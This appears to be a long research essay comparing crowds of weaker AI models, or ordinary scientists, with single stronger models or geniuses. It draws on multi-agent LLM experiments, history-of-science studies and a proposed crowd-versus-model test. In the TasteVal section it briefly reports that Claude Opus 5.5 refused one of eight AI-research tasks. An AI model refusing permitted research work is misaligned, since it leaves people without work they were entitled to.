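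Amdahl's law explains why extra workers don't help with a task like this, but not why they made the result so much worse. The teams lost between 39% and 70% of the single agent's score because they had to split a fixed budget and because they divided work that they should have kept together. An orchestrator could have given the entire job to one sub-agent and lost very little. So the losses are partly due to bad management, which better models might avoid.

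Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a test's tasks. This is partly because a stronger agent leaves less room for improvement. If it already succeeds 90% of the time, the score can rise by at most ten percentage points. The 45% threshold is approximate, since the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in scores, and on two of the six tests each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

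Newer models don't seem to overturn these results. According to the study, the same arrangements still worked better on frontier models outside the original nine, and the 2026 journal version is titled "Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration". But whether a model passes the 45% threshold depends on the task as well as the model. As models improve, they pass it on today's tests but still score below it on harder ones, where a team may help again.

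### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M a message that someone writes on the basis of C. The message can't contain more information about the answer than the material behind it, so

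I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The reason is simple. An agent that has C could write the same message to itself and then carry on exactly as the team would have done, so the best possible single agent can always match the best possible team.

The experiment compared a single agent with teams of agents on questions that require several facts, such as finding a person's birthplace and then the river that runs through it. Both had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent was right 39.0% of the time on average, and debate, the best of five kinds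 of team, was right 38.0% of the time. With 100 tokens, debate led by eight points, but neither could do any useful reasoning with so few. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it.

A team and a single agent given the same token budget may use different amounts of it. On one of the two tests, two kinds of team with Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the single agent 66% to 60% with a budget of 500 tokens. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent tended to stop its visible reasoning well before reaching the limit. A team showed more reasoning under the same limit because it called the model several times.

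The inequality also describes an ideal reader, whereas real models overlook things in long or cluttered text. If an agent can use only a degraded version of C, a message that picks out the relevant facts may help it more than all of C. Tran and Kiela therefore expected teams to catch up when a single agent uses its context badly. The argument also assumes that the single agent has all the information the team has, which is false if the sub-agents search different sources and the single agent lacks the budget to search them all.

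Agents that hold different information may fail to share it. In an experiment in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, each received part of the evidence for choosing among four candidates. The evidence they had in common pointed to the wrong candidate. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After debating, the five copies chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All five agents mentioned all of their unique evidence on only 6% of the questions. A stronger model would probably share more, but a real project also has far more information to share than this experiment's very short list of clues.

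Large teams might do worse because their conversations are long and hard to read. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with one to eight copies of Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 that spoke in turn, each reading everything before it. Teams of the smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were no more accurate than a single copy. With the larger models, of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the team grew. The researchers then padded the conversations with neutral filler so that all teams read equally long texts, but accuracy still fell in the larger teams. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. The researchers attributed the fall to repeated and conflicting arguments. That may be right, but each score comes from 17 questions asked three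 times, so chance could account for much of the difference.

### How many copies a team counts as

A thousand copies that always give the same answer are no more use than one. Statisticians have a standard way to express this. Suppose N answers have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they vary independently and 1 means that they are always the same. Their average is then as reliable as the average of

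N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, this effective team size stays below 2 however large N becomes.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let the correlation ρ vary with the number of agents N, setting ρ = cN^(−β). The parameter c reflects how much the agents' answers overlap to begin with, and β describes how quickly that overlap shrinks as agents join. If β is zero, the overlap doesn't shrink and the effective size can't exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but only roughly as N^β. At β = 0.25, for example, doubling the effective size of a large team takes about 16 times as many agents. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only when β is 1 or more.

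The main experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. On a set of arithmetic word problems, debating agents had c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. For 30 agents, ρ is 0.57 × 30^(−0.014), or about 0.54, and the effective size is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.54), or 1.8. Agents that reviewed only their own earlier answers had c = 0.34 and β = 0.252, which makes ρ about 0.14 and the effective size 5.8.

| Agents | Effective size when debating | Effective size when reviewing alone |
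|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 (extrapolated) | 1.9 | 16.5 |

Debate reduces the variety of answers because agents tend to adopt the most common one. Agents that read irrelevant answers to other problems kept about as much variety as those that reviewed their own work. Surprisingly, the loss of variety hardly affected the results. Single agents solved about 10% of these problems, while teams solved 26% to 28% after revision and a vote, whether or not they debated. The teams that never talked did about two percentage points better, so the improvement evidently came from taking a second look at the problem.

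The figures in the table measure how varied the answers are, and a lack of variety can be harmless. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B alone answered 87% of a set of hard exam questions correctly, and five debating copies of it counted as 1.02 agents. Much of their agreement must have been on the right answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured how far the copies were right and wrong on the same problems. By that measure, the effective size levelled off on the arithmetic problems whether or not the agents communicated, so much of the correlation must come from their shared training.

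Discussion can still lead agents to agree on wrong answers more often. In *PACE*'s experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, five debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of exam questions, while five separate answers were unanimous and wrong on 2.4%. Someone who treats agreement as a sign of correctness would therefore be misled far more often by the debaters.

Mixing models helps more than changing how they communicate. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models had c = 0.35 on the arithmetic problems, which raises the limit from about 1.8 to 2.9. The four shogi programs that voted on moves also gained from their differences. Larger and newer models gave more uniform answers. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had c = 0.77, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.95, so 30 copies of either would count as little more than one.

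All this applies when a team votes or averages. With a reliable verifier, one right answer is enough, however many copies disagree with it.

### Weak teams with a strong organizer

Small models can sometimes match a larger one. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a team from Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. An orchestrator planned the work and called on three sub-agents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. They compared the team with a single Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that could use the same tools.

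| Test | Team of 8B models | Single 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA (practical tasks with tools) | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine facts) | 14.0% | 15.0% |

The team's score on GAIA depended most on whether the orchestrator could reason before acting, which raised the score from 12.7% to 23.0%. With a reasoning orchestrator, the size of the sub-agents made almost no difference. The team scored 23.0% when each sub-agent had 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6% when each had 32 billion.

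This is weaker evidence for the numbers view than it looks. The sub-agents worked one at a time, never in parallel. A single 8B model with the same tools and thinking enabled scored 21.8% on GAIA, so teamwork can explain little of the result on that test. The team did add a lot on the mathematics test, where the single 8B model scored 40%. One likely reason is that the orchestrator worked from a short summary that it rebuilt at each turn, while the single agents reread their entire history. That would fit Tran and Kiela's exception for agents that use their context badly.

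Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had eight agents separately research each question, then had a ninth search through the records of their work and write the final answer. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model, in all nine roles, the average score on six tests was 47.9, compared with 30.0 for a single run. A single run of MiniMax-M2.5, which has 229 billion parameters, averaged 44.0. On these tests, then, nine copies of the smaller model, or possibly fewer, were enough to match one run of the larger. When MiniMax-M2.5 also filled all nine roles, it was ahead again, with an average of 57.3.

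On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GLM-4.7-Flash answered 27% of questions correctly in one run and 33% with a majority vote over eight runs. A ninth agent raised this to 56% because it read the evidence behind each answer and could choose one that only a minority of the runs had given. That is close to the 59% of questions that at least one of the eight runs had answered correctly.

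The weaker model's eight runs were most useful when the stronger MiniMax model read them. On one test, this combination answered more questions correctly than the eight runs had solved between them, so it must have put together some right answers from eight wrong ones. Neither a vote nor a verifier could have done this. The weaker copies had evidently found useful pieces that they failed to combine. This gives some support to both views, because the weaker copies did most of the searching and their work was more useful once a stronger model had read it.

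### A project that divided a known proof

The models in these experiments date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones have taken on far larger jobs. Sixteen copies of Claude had already written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system, for about $20,000, as Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In a much larger project, agents formalized a mathematical proof, rewriting it in enough detail for a computer to check every step.

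Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, mathematicians began formalizing the theorem in Lean, which they expected to take years. In August 2026, Anthropic used dozens of Claude agents to formalize it in 11 days. The agents ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote about six billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean, and the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. If 50 agents shared the work equally, one agent working at the same pace would have needed about a year and a half.

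The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, had helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents consulted this tree to decide what to prove next. Each statement also had a description in ordinary language, so that agents could find existing theorems instead of proving them again.

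Prove2Me stored statements and proofs in separate files, which is close to what Parnas had recommended to programmers. If theorem A depends on theorem B, an agent that knows exactly what B states can use it to prove A while another agent is still proving B. This splits a long chain of reasoning, which looks like a serial task, into thousands of jobs that agents can do in almost any order. Lean then checks that the pieces fit together, so the agents don't have to discuss it.

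But this works only if someone knows the right intermediate statements. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, and mathematicians had already laid out its main intermediate statements. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, also occasionally told the agents which parts to do first. Anthropic didn't describe any attempt by a single agent or by an older model on the same platform, so it's unclear how much a better model contributed. Organization did make a large difference, since agents that could do the mathematics had failed without it.

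Lean also protected the team from errors that copies share. If every agent has the same misconception about a theorem, the false proof still fails Lean's check, and the team only loses time. Agents in a debate lack this protection, because a mistake they all accept becomes the team's answer.

A team looking for a new proof can use the same checker, but it starts without the list of intermediate statements. Until an agent thinks of them, the team cannot divide up the work in this way.

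## Whether science depends on many researchers or a few exceptional ones

Scientists have often arrived at the same new idea independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each developed the theory of evolution by natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of these multiple discoveries. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton used such cases to work out what a genius contributes.

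Merton argued that somebody else would eventually have made any discovery a genius made. But a genius makes many discoveries and most other scientists make few, so he thought it would take many of them to replace one genius. He repeated the argument in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), where he called a genius "the functional equivalent of a considerable array of other scientists". His position is very close to the view that science depends on many researchers.

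Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) reports that the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 discoveries that other scientists also made independently, and that it took 30 other men to contribute what he did over his career.

The true rate could be lower, because the 30 men presumably spent only part of their careers on the work that matched Kelvin's. It could also be much higher, because the count leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Merton admitted that historians usually don't know how many people did. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the 32 discoveries took about 320 attempts. The successful rivals may not have been ordinary scientists either. Leibniz wasn't, so the fact that both he and Newton invented calculus doesn't show that a crowd of average mathematicians could have.

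### Discoveries that only one person made

The main weakness of Merton's argument is that he could count only the discoveries that other people also made, which may be the easier ones. If Kelvin had ideas that nobody else could have had, they are missing from the 32 discoveries Merton counted. A count like this can therefore never show that Kelvin was irreplaceable by any number of other researchers.

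Merton replied that all discoveries are multiples in principle. Many seem unique only because rivals stop working on a problem once someone publishes the answer. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

Merton's case is also helped by the fact that chance alone can leave a discovery with only one discoverer. Suppose 100 equally able scientists work on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it. There is a 37% chance that nobody succeeds, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Most discoveries would then have a single discoverer, even though any of the 100 could have made them. Merton worried that funding bodies would treat such overlapping efforts as waste. In this example, cutting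 the field from 100 scientists to 10 would lower the chance of a solution from 63% to 10%.

Few discoveries are made independently more than once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said it had happened to their current project. If the typical project was half finished at the time of the survey, rivals would beat scientists to about 2.5% of their projects. In structural biology, where researchers register each protein structure they work out, separate teams found the same structure in 2.9% of cases.

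If the chance that someone else publishes an idea stays at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is 54% to 67%. Important ideas probably have a higher chance of rediscovery. The most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody else has published the idea after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concluded that plenty of other researchers would find the central ideas if the original discoverers didn't, but few would find the more peripheral ones.

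These low rates don't show that other scientists couldn't have made the discoveries, because in most cases nobody else was trying. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the United States who might know how to solve it. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. It's more likely that American mathematicians lacked the Soviets' decades of work than that they lacked the ability to solve the problem.

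A late rediscovery is also weaker evidence for the numbers view than an early one. Cavendish found Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827, using a steady source of electric current that Cavendish had lacked. The rediscovery shows what a later scientist could do with better equipment, but not how many scientists in 1781 it would have taken to match Cavendish. The exchange rate between a genius and ordinary researchers also depends on the period considered. If the genius brings an idea forward by 46 years, the rate is enormous over ten years but perhaps modest over a century.

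### Average scientists and giants

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset claimed that experimental science owes much of its progress to "men astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation from The Spectator, 1972). Sociologists call this the Ortega hypothesis. The Newton hypothesis is that progress rests on a few exceptional scientists. It is named after Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants.

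These hypotheses differ slightly from the numbers view and the quality view. Ortega thought that leading scientists need the work of average ones. The numbers view is the stronger claim that enough average scientists could replace the leading ones. Someone who holds the quality view can agree that Darwin needed other people's specimens and still doubt that the collectors would have thought of natural selection.

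The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis by examining which papers physicists cite. In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), they found that a relatively small number of physicists produced the work that later discoveries built on. Even minor papers relied disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test on nearly 870,000 papers from 2003 and their 9.8 million references. If Ortega was right, the most cited papers should cite moderately cited work as often as other papers do, whereas under the Newton hypothesis they should cite highly cited work more often. In all four broad fields, the top 1% of papers cited highly cited work more often than less cited papers did. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and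 much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

Authors might cite papers because they are already famous, so Bornmann and colleagues repeated the test using only references to papers from 2002. Authors writing soon afterwards couldn't have known how often others would cite those papers. The results hardly changed, but popular topics could still have affected them. A paper on a popular topic tends to attract many citations and to cite other papers on that topic, which also attract many.

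A larger problem is that citations record successes. If a model attempts a problem 10,000 times and succeeds once, only the success is worth citing, even though it may have depended on making the other 9,999 attempts. Similarly, scientists may get no citations for ruling out bad ideas. So if luck plays a large part in who succeeds, the numbers view also predicts that citations will be concentrated on a few people. Cole and Cole's finding is strong evidence that scientists use the work of a few people, but much weaker evidence that those few would have done as well without the rest, or that nobody could have taken their place.

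Citations also partly measure reputation. Famous scientists tend to get extra credit, which Merton called the Matthew effect. He cited a survey in which psychologists chose 15% to 23% of the articles they read because of who had written them. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, traced errors that spread through the literature on the Ortega hypothesis and concluded that some authors had cited papers without looking at them. Reference lists also rarely mention the technicians who built the equipment.

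### More researchers and larger teams

Economists have more often studied the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several industries. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the percentage improvement per researcher has fallen by over 94%.

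The size of the fall depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in the early 1970s and means adding billions today, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously. Percentages are a reasonable choice if each doubling is about equally useful.

Both views can explain this result. On the numbers view, each doubling was harder than the last, but companies hired enough people to achieve it anyway. On the quality view, a small group of exceptional engineers may have produced most of the progress while the extra staff added little. The total number of researchers doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a growing workforce with steadily better tools was enough to keep up the pace for decades.

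In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones offered another reason for falling output per person, which he called the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Scientists can train for longer or learn a narrower subject, and narrow specialists need collaborators. Jones found that inventors were starting later, specializing more and working in larger teams. In another study, he found that the age at which people did Nobel-winning work or made great inventions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

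The burden of knowledge is consistent with both views. Several specialists can cover a subject too large for any one of them, as supporters of the numbers view would expect. But a mind that could master all their specialties wouldn't need the team, and it might notice a connection that none of the specialists knew enough to see. The burden of knowledge explains why modern science uses teams, but it doesn't show that teams are as good as such a mind would be.

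In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi measured the growth of research teams using 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams also received more citations than papers by single authors, and the gap grew over time. By the end of the period, a team's paper in science or engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

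This evidence fits the numbers view, but it could also fit the view that a few exceptional researchers matter most, because a team is more likely than a single author to include one. If one scientist in 20 is exceptional, a single author has a 5% chance of being exceptional, while a team of four has a 19% chance of including at least one such scientist. The team would then be nearly four times as likely to produce an outstanding paper, even if the other three members contributed nothing. Good scientists may also find it easier to attract collaborators and money. Separating the two views would require knowing how able each author was before joining the team.

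Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans came closer to this in 2019 with a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They wanted to distinguish work that changes a field's direction from work that develops existing ideas. For each paper, they looked at later papers that cited either the paper or its references. Let a be the number that cited only the paper, b the number that cited both, and c the number that cited only the references. The paper's disruption score is

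(a − b) / (a + b + c).

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper but not the work before it, and a score near −1 means that they cite both. Small teams had higher scores on average, and large teams were better at developing already prominent ideas. Single authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one.

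The difference remained when the researchers compared papers the same person had written in teams of different sizes, so a preference for small teams among more original people can't be the whole explanation. The result is therefore good evidence about organization, but weak evidence about whether numbers can replace quality, because ten people working alone are as many workers as a team of ten. If single authors are more original, the best way to use a large number of scientists may be to leave most of them in small groups, which also avoids much of the work of coordinating them.

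### Olympiad scores and the deaths of stars

To find out how much individual ability matters, researchers need a measure of it from before a scientist's career begins. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) uses scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high-school students solve six problems for up to 42 points. It follows all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000.

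Each extra point a contestant scored was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.3% more citations, after allowing for the contestant's country and year. So a contestant who scored ten points more than another would typically publish about 30% more and receive about 50% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

The differences were much larger for the rarest achievements. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) found that one in 56 gold medallists had won a major science prize, compared with one in 862 graduates of Caltech, which had the best record of the ten universities examined.

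Both views predict that abler students will achieve more, so finding that they do doesn't favour either one. The size of the difference is more informative. Two lower-scoring contestants would together receive more citations than one who scored ten points higher. It would take about 50 graduates of leading departments for the chance that at least one wins a Fields Medal to equal a single gold medallist's chance. The number of people needed to match one abler person seems to rise with the difficulty of the achievement, as the quality view predicts, but a university could employ even 50 people.

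The figure of 50 probably also exaggerates the difference in what these people contributed. At most four people win the Fields Medal every four years, and a winner who is only slightly better than the next candidate gets all the credit. Merton called the people who just miss out occupants of the forty-first chair, because the French Academy had only 40 seats and so never admitted Descartes or Pascal. The comparison also rests on only about nine medalists among the 4,710 contestants.

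Ability alone did not determine how much research contestants produced. Those from low-income countries published 34% less than those from rich countries with the same scores, received 56% fewer citations, and were 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics. Some may have had good careers outside mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule think that other mathematicians can't easily make up for the lost work, though they didn't check whether any theorems went unproved.

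A scientist's unexpected death comes closer to an experiment, because it removes one person from a field for reasons mostly unrelated to the state of the research. If the quality view is right, the loss of an exceptional scientist should leave a gap that others can't fill, whereas on the numbers view they should fill it fairly soon.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of 112 leading scientists who died early and unexpectedly. In 2010, they reported that the collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% after the deaths and didn't recover. This suggests that the leading scientists had been giving their collaborators something hard to replace, such as ideas. Merton had noticed that eminent scientists often train other eminent scientists. Of 55 American Nobel laureates, 34 had worked under earlier laureates when they were young.

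In 2019, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen studied what happened to whole fields after 452 leading life scientists died. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, but people who had never worked with them published about 8% more. Within five years, these newcomers had made up for the papers the collaborators no longer wrote. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

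This is the best evidence here that other scientists can replace a leading one, but it has an important limitation. Newcomers seemed reluctant to enter a field while its star was alive, perhaps because the star's allies influenced which work got money and attention. The star's death removed that obstacle, so the field could have gained from new people even if the star's own ideas were irreplaceable. The newcomers could also build on everything the star had published, so they didn't have to repeat the discoveries that had made the star famous.

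### Less able recruits or harder problems

Nearly all the evidence about growing fields is hard to interpret because output per person can fall for two reasons. A small field may attract mainly the people who are best at it, and as it grows it has to recruit people who are less able on average. Scientists also solve the easy problems first and leave the hard ones for their successors. If new recruits contribute much less than the first members did, ability matters a great deal and adding people is a poor substitute for it. But if the problems have become harder, the new recruits could be as able as the first members.

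The chip example shows how less able recruits and harder problems can combine. Suppose that a field always recruits the ablest people available, and that the nth-best researcher does 1/√n as much work as the best. The hundredth researcher then does a tenth as much. The total work done grows roughly as the square root of the field's size, so 18 times as many researchers do about 4.2 times as much work. Since chips kept improving at the same percentage rate, each doubling would have required about 4.2 times as much work as before. Under these assumptions, less able recruits and harder problems contribute equally to the fall in progress per researcher.

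Less able recruits could explain the whole fall only if the 17 researchers hired for each original one had added nothing. It is hard to believe that companies would pay so many researchers who added nothing, so at least some of the fall probably comes from harder problems or the growing burden of knowledge.

Bloom and colleagues also partly adjusted for ability. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a recruit who earns half as much counts as half a researcher. This adjusts for ability only to the extent that pay reflects it. But recruits may not have become less able. A century ago, most of the world's talented children had no chance of becoming scientists, and a field that starts recruiting from more countries can grow without lowering its standards.

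Comparing people of the same measured ability across generations would help. If the Olympiad gold medallists of 2005 are producing much less at 35 than those of 1985 did at that age, less able recruits can't be the reason. The comparison would need care, because observers think the Olympiad has become harder, and mathematicians' publishing habits have changed.

The same problem affects comparisons between geniuses of different periods. A physicist as able as Newton could not discover the laws of motion today, because they are already known. The most famous scientists may have achieved more than their successors partly because they came first.

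### The narrow range of human ability

All of these studies compare people with other people. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, while few adults have a brain more than a third larger or smaller than average. Brain size is a crude measure, but Kelvin and the 30 men who matched him had similar brains, had read many of the same books, and could understand each other's papers. It isn't surprising that the number of scientists needed to match an exceptional one is in the tens.

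A discovery that required an ability no human has would be missing from the history of science, so it could not be counted as a multiple discovery or credited to a lone genius. Merton's claim that someone else would eventually have made every discovery can therefore be true of everything people have discovered and still be false of what a better mind could discover.

Extending the rates beyond the human range is mostly guesswork. Suppose a mind as far above Kelvin as he was above his rivals were worth 30 Kelvins, or 900 rivals, and each further step of the same size multiplied the number by 30. A mind five steps above the rivals would then be worth about 24 million of them, more than twice the number of researchers in the world. But the multiple might shrink with each step, or there might be a point beyond which no number of lesser minds could match a greater one, as seems to be true of chimpanzees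 and humans.

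## Behaviour that would show a better mind

AI developers can compare many copies of an old model with a single copy of a better one, because they can keep the old model after training the new one and run as many copies of it as they can pay for. The copies of the old model are the ordinary workers, and the single copy of the new model is the candidate for a better mind. A very similar test with people would mean hiring thousands of copies of one average physicist to see whether together they match Lord Kelvin, which nobody can do.

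### A test with copies of an older model

The examiner first sets the same conditions for both sides. Suppose the task is to solve 100 unsolved mathematical problems. Each side gets 48 hours, the same library of published papers, the same software, and a proof checker to verify its solutions. Unsolved problems are a good choice because the answers can't have been in either model's training data.

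The examiner then gives the problems to more and more copies of the old model and tries to organize them better. The copies might begin by working separately, then get an orchestrator, then a shared record of everything they have proved. The examiner should choose between these arrangements on a different set of problems, because anyone who tries enough of them on the same 100 will find one that does well by luck. The search ends when neither more copies nor another arrangement raises the score much. The results might look like this:

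| Copies of the old model | Problems solved by separate attempts | Problems solved with the best organization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 15 | 17 |
| 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 32 |

Finally, one copy of the new model works on the problems for 48 hours. It may be faster than the old model, so the examiner lets it write only as many tokens as one copy of the old model can write in that time. Without this limit, speed alone might explain a higher score.

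If the new model solves 20 problems, fewer than 100 well-organized copies of the old one can match it, as the numbers view predicts. If it solves 60, that is strong evidence for the quality view. The last tenfold increase in copies added only two problems, and even if every further tenfold increase added two more, the old model would need a billion billion copies to reach 60.

A score of 37 would be ambiguous. Suppose the new model and the crowd both solve the same 27 problems, the new model solves ten that the crowd missed, and the crowd solves five that the new model missed. If each of the 15 problems that only one side solved was equally likely to go to either, the new model would get ten or more of them 15% of the time. A test with 400 problems could make luck an unlikely explanation, since the new model would get at least 40 of 60 such problems by chance less than 1% of the time.

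But a longer test wouldn't show whether a larger crowd could catch up. About three million copies would reach 37 if each tenfold increase kept adding two problems, but no number would if the gains kept shrinking. Organizing the copies differently might also close the gap, since better organization had already added eight problems at 10,000 copies. The examiner could conclude only that the exchange rate is above 10,000 for the arrangements tried so far.

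Real results rarely come with so many controls, so people tend to look for particular signs of a better mind. But extra workers or extra thinking time can also produce each of these signs.

### Solving at once what many attempts never solved

A new model looks better than an older one if it solves a problem on its first attempt after the older model failed thousands of times. The older model may still have had a tiny chance of success, since it is hard to prove that a model could never solve a problem. The new model's single attempt may also include many different approaches. Suppose one approach takes 10,000 tokens to try and works one time in 500. A run of 13 million tokens, the average for the Navier–Stokes agents, has room for 1,300 approaches, which gives a 93% chance that at least one works. One agent can therefore do the work of many by trying approaches in turn. A fair comparison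 would give the old model the same number of tokens, both in one long run and split across many short ones.

Outsiders can't tell how many approaches the model tried for most of the 372 results that OpenAI published in October 2026. Leech and colleagues found that only ten came with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. But only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by checking one case after another. Most were general proofs, for which checking cases isn't enough, but the model may still have searched through many lines of argument before one worked.

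### Needing fewer experiments

A better researcher might learn more from each experiment and so need fewer of them. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts essay from the time of GPT-4, suggests that if progress in AI research depends on a steady succession of small results, a superintelligent researcher might be only three times as productive as a person. If people regularly miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already have, the factor might be a thousand.

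Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured a version of this advantage. They wrote eight tasks in AI research and kept the details secret so that models couldn't train on them. They also published a similar task as an example, in which the researcher chooses which web pages in nine languages to train a small language model on. The lower the model's prediction error, the better the score.

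The model under test was the Researcher, which described experiments and interpreted their results. Claude Opus 4.8 was always the Coder, which wrote and ran the programs and reported back. The Researcher never saw the code and couldn't run experiments itself. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip, to use within 120 hours, and the chip ran one experiment at a time.

Human experts did the Researcher's job under the same limits and with the same Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 of them, many from leading AI companies and universities, and paid each to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

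The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it needed roughly 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because multipliers often differed greatly from task to task, and Opus 5.5 completed only seven of the eight tasks because it refused one.

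The Coder was the same for everyone, so Opus 5.5's advantage had to come from choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, not from writing better programs or using more chips. The comparison also somewhat favoured the experts, since their figure comes from their best attempt while each model's figure averages six runs per task.

But the 40 hours didn't include the Researcher's own thinking. To see how much thinking mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model began writing down numerical predictions in advance and setting conditions for abandoning an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the confidence interval includes no improvement, and its result was statistically indistinguishable from that of Opus 5.5. It also cost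 42% more than Opus 5.5. An older model may therefore make up for worse judgement by thinking longer.

A crowd might do the same. Ten copies of an old model could each propose an experiment, then argue together about the likely results and run only the most promising one, which would use no extra time on the chip. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't test teams of models or of experts. Their figure of 2.3 compares one model with one person at a time, so it doesn't show how many people would match a model, and nobody knows how a well-organized team of all 24 experts would have done. However, an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including salary, which would pay for 32 runs of Opus 5.5.

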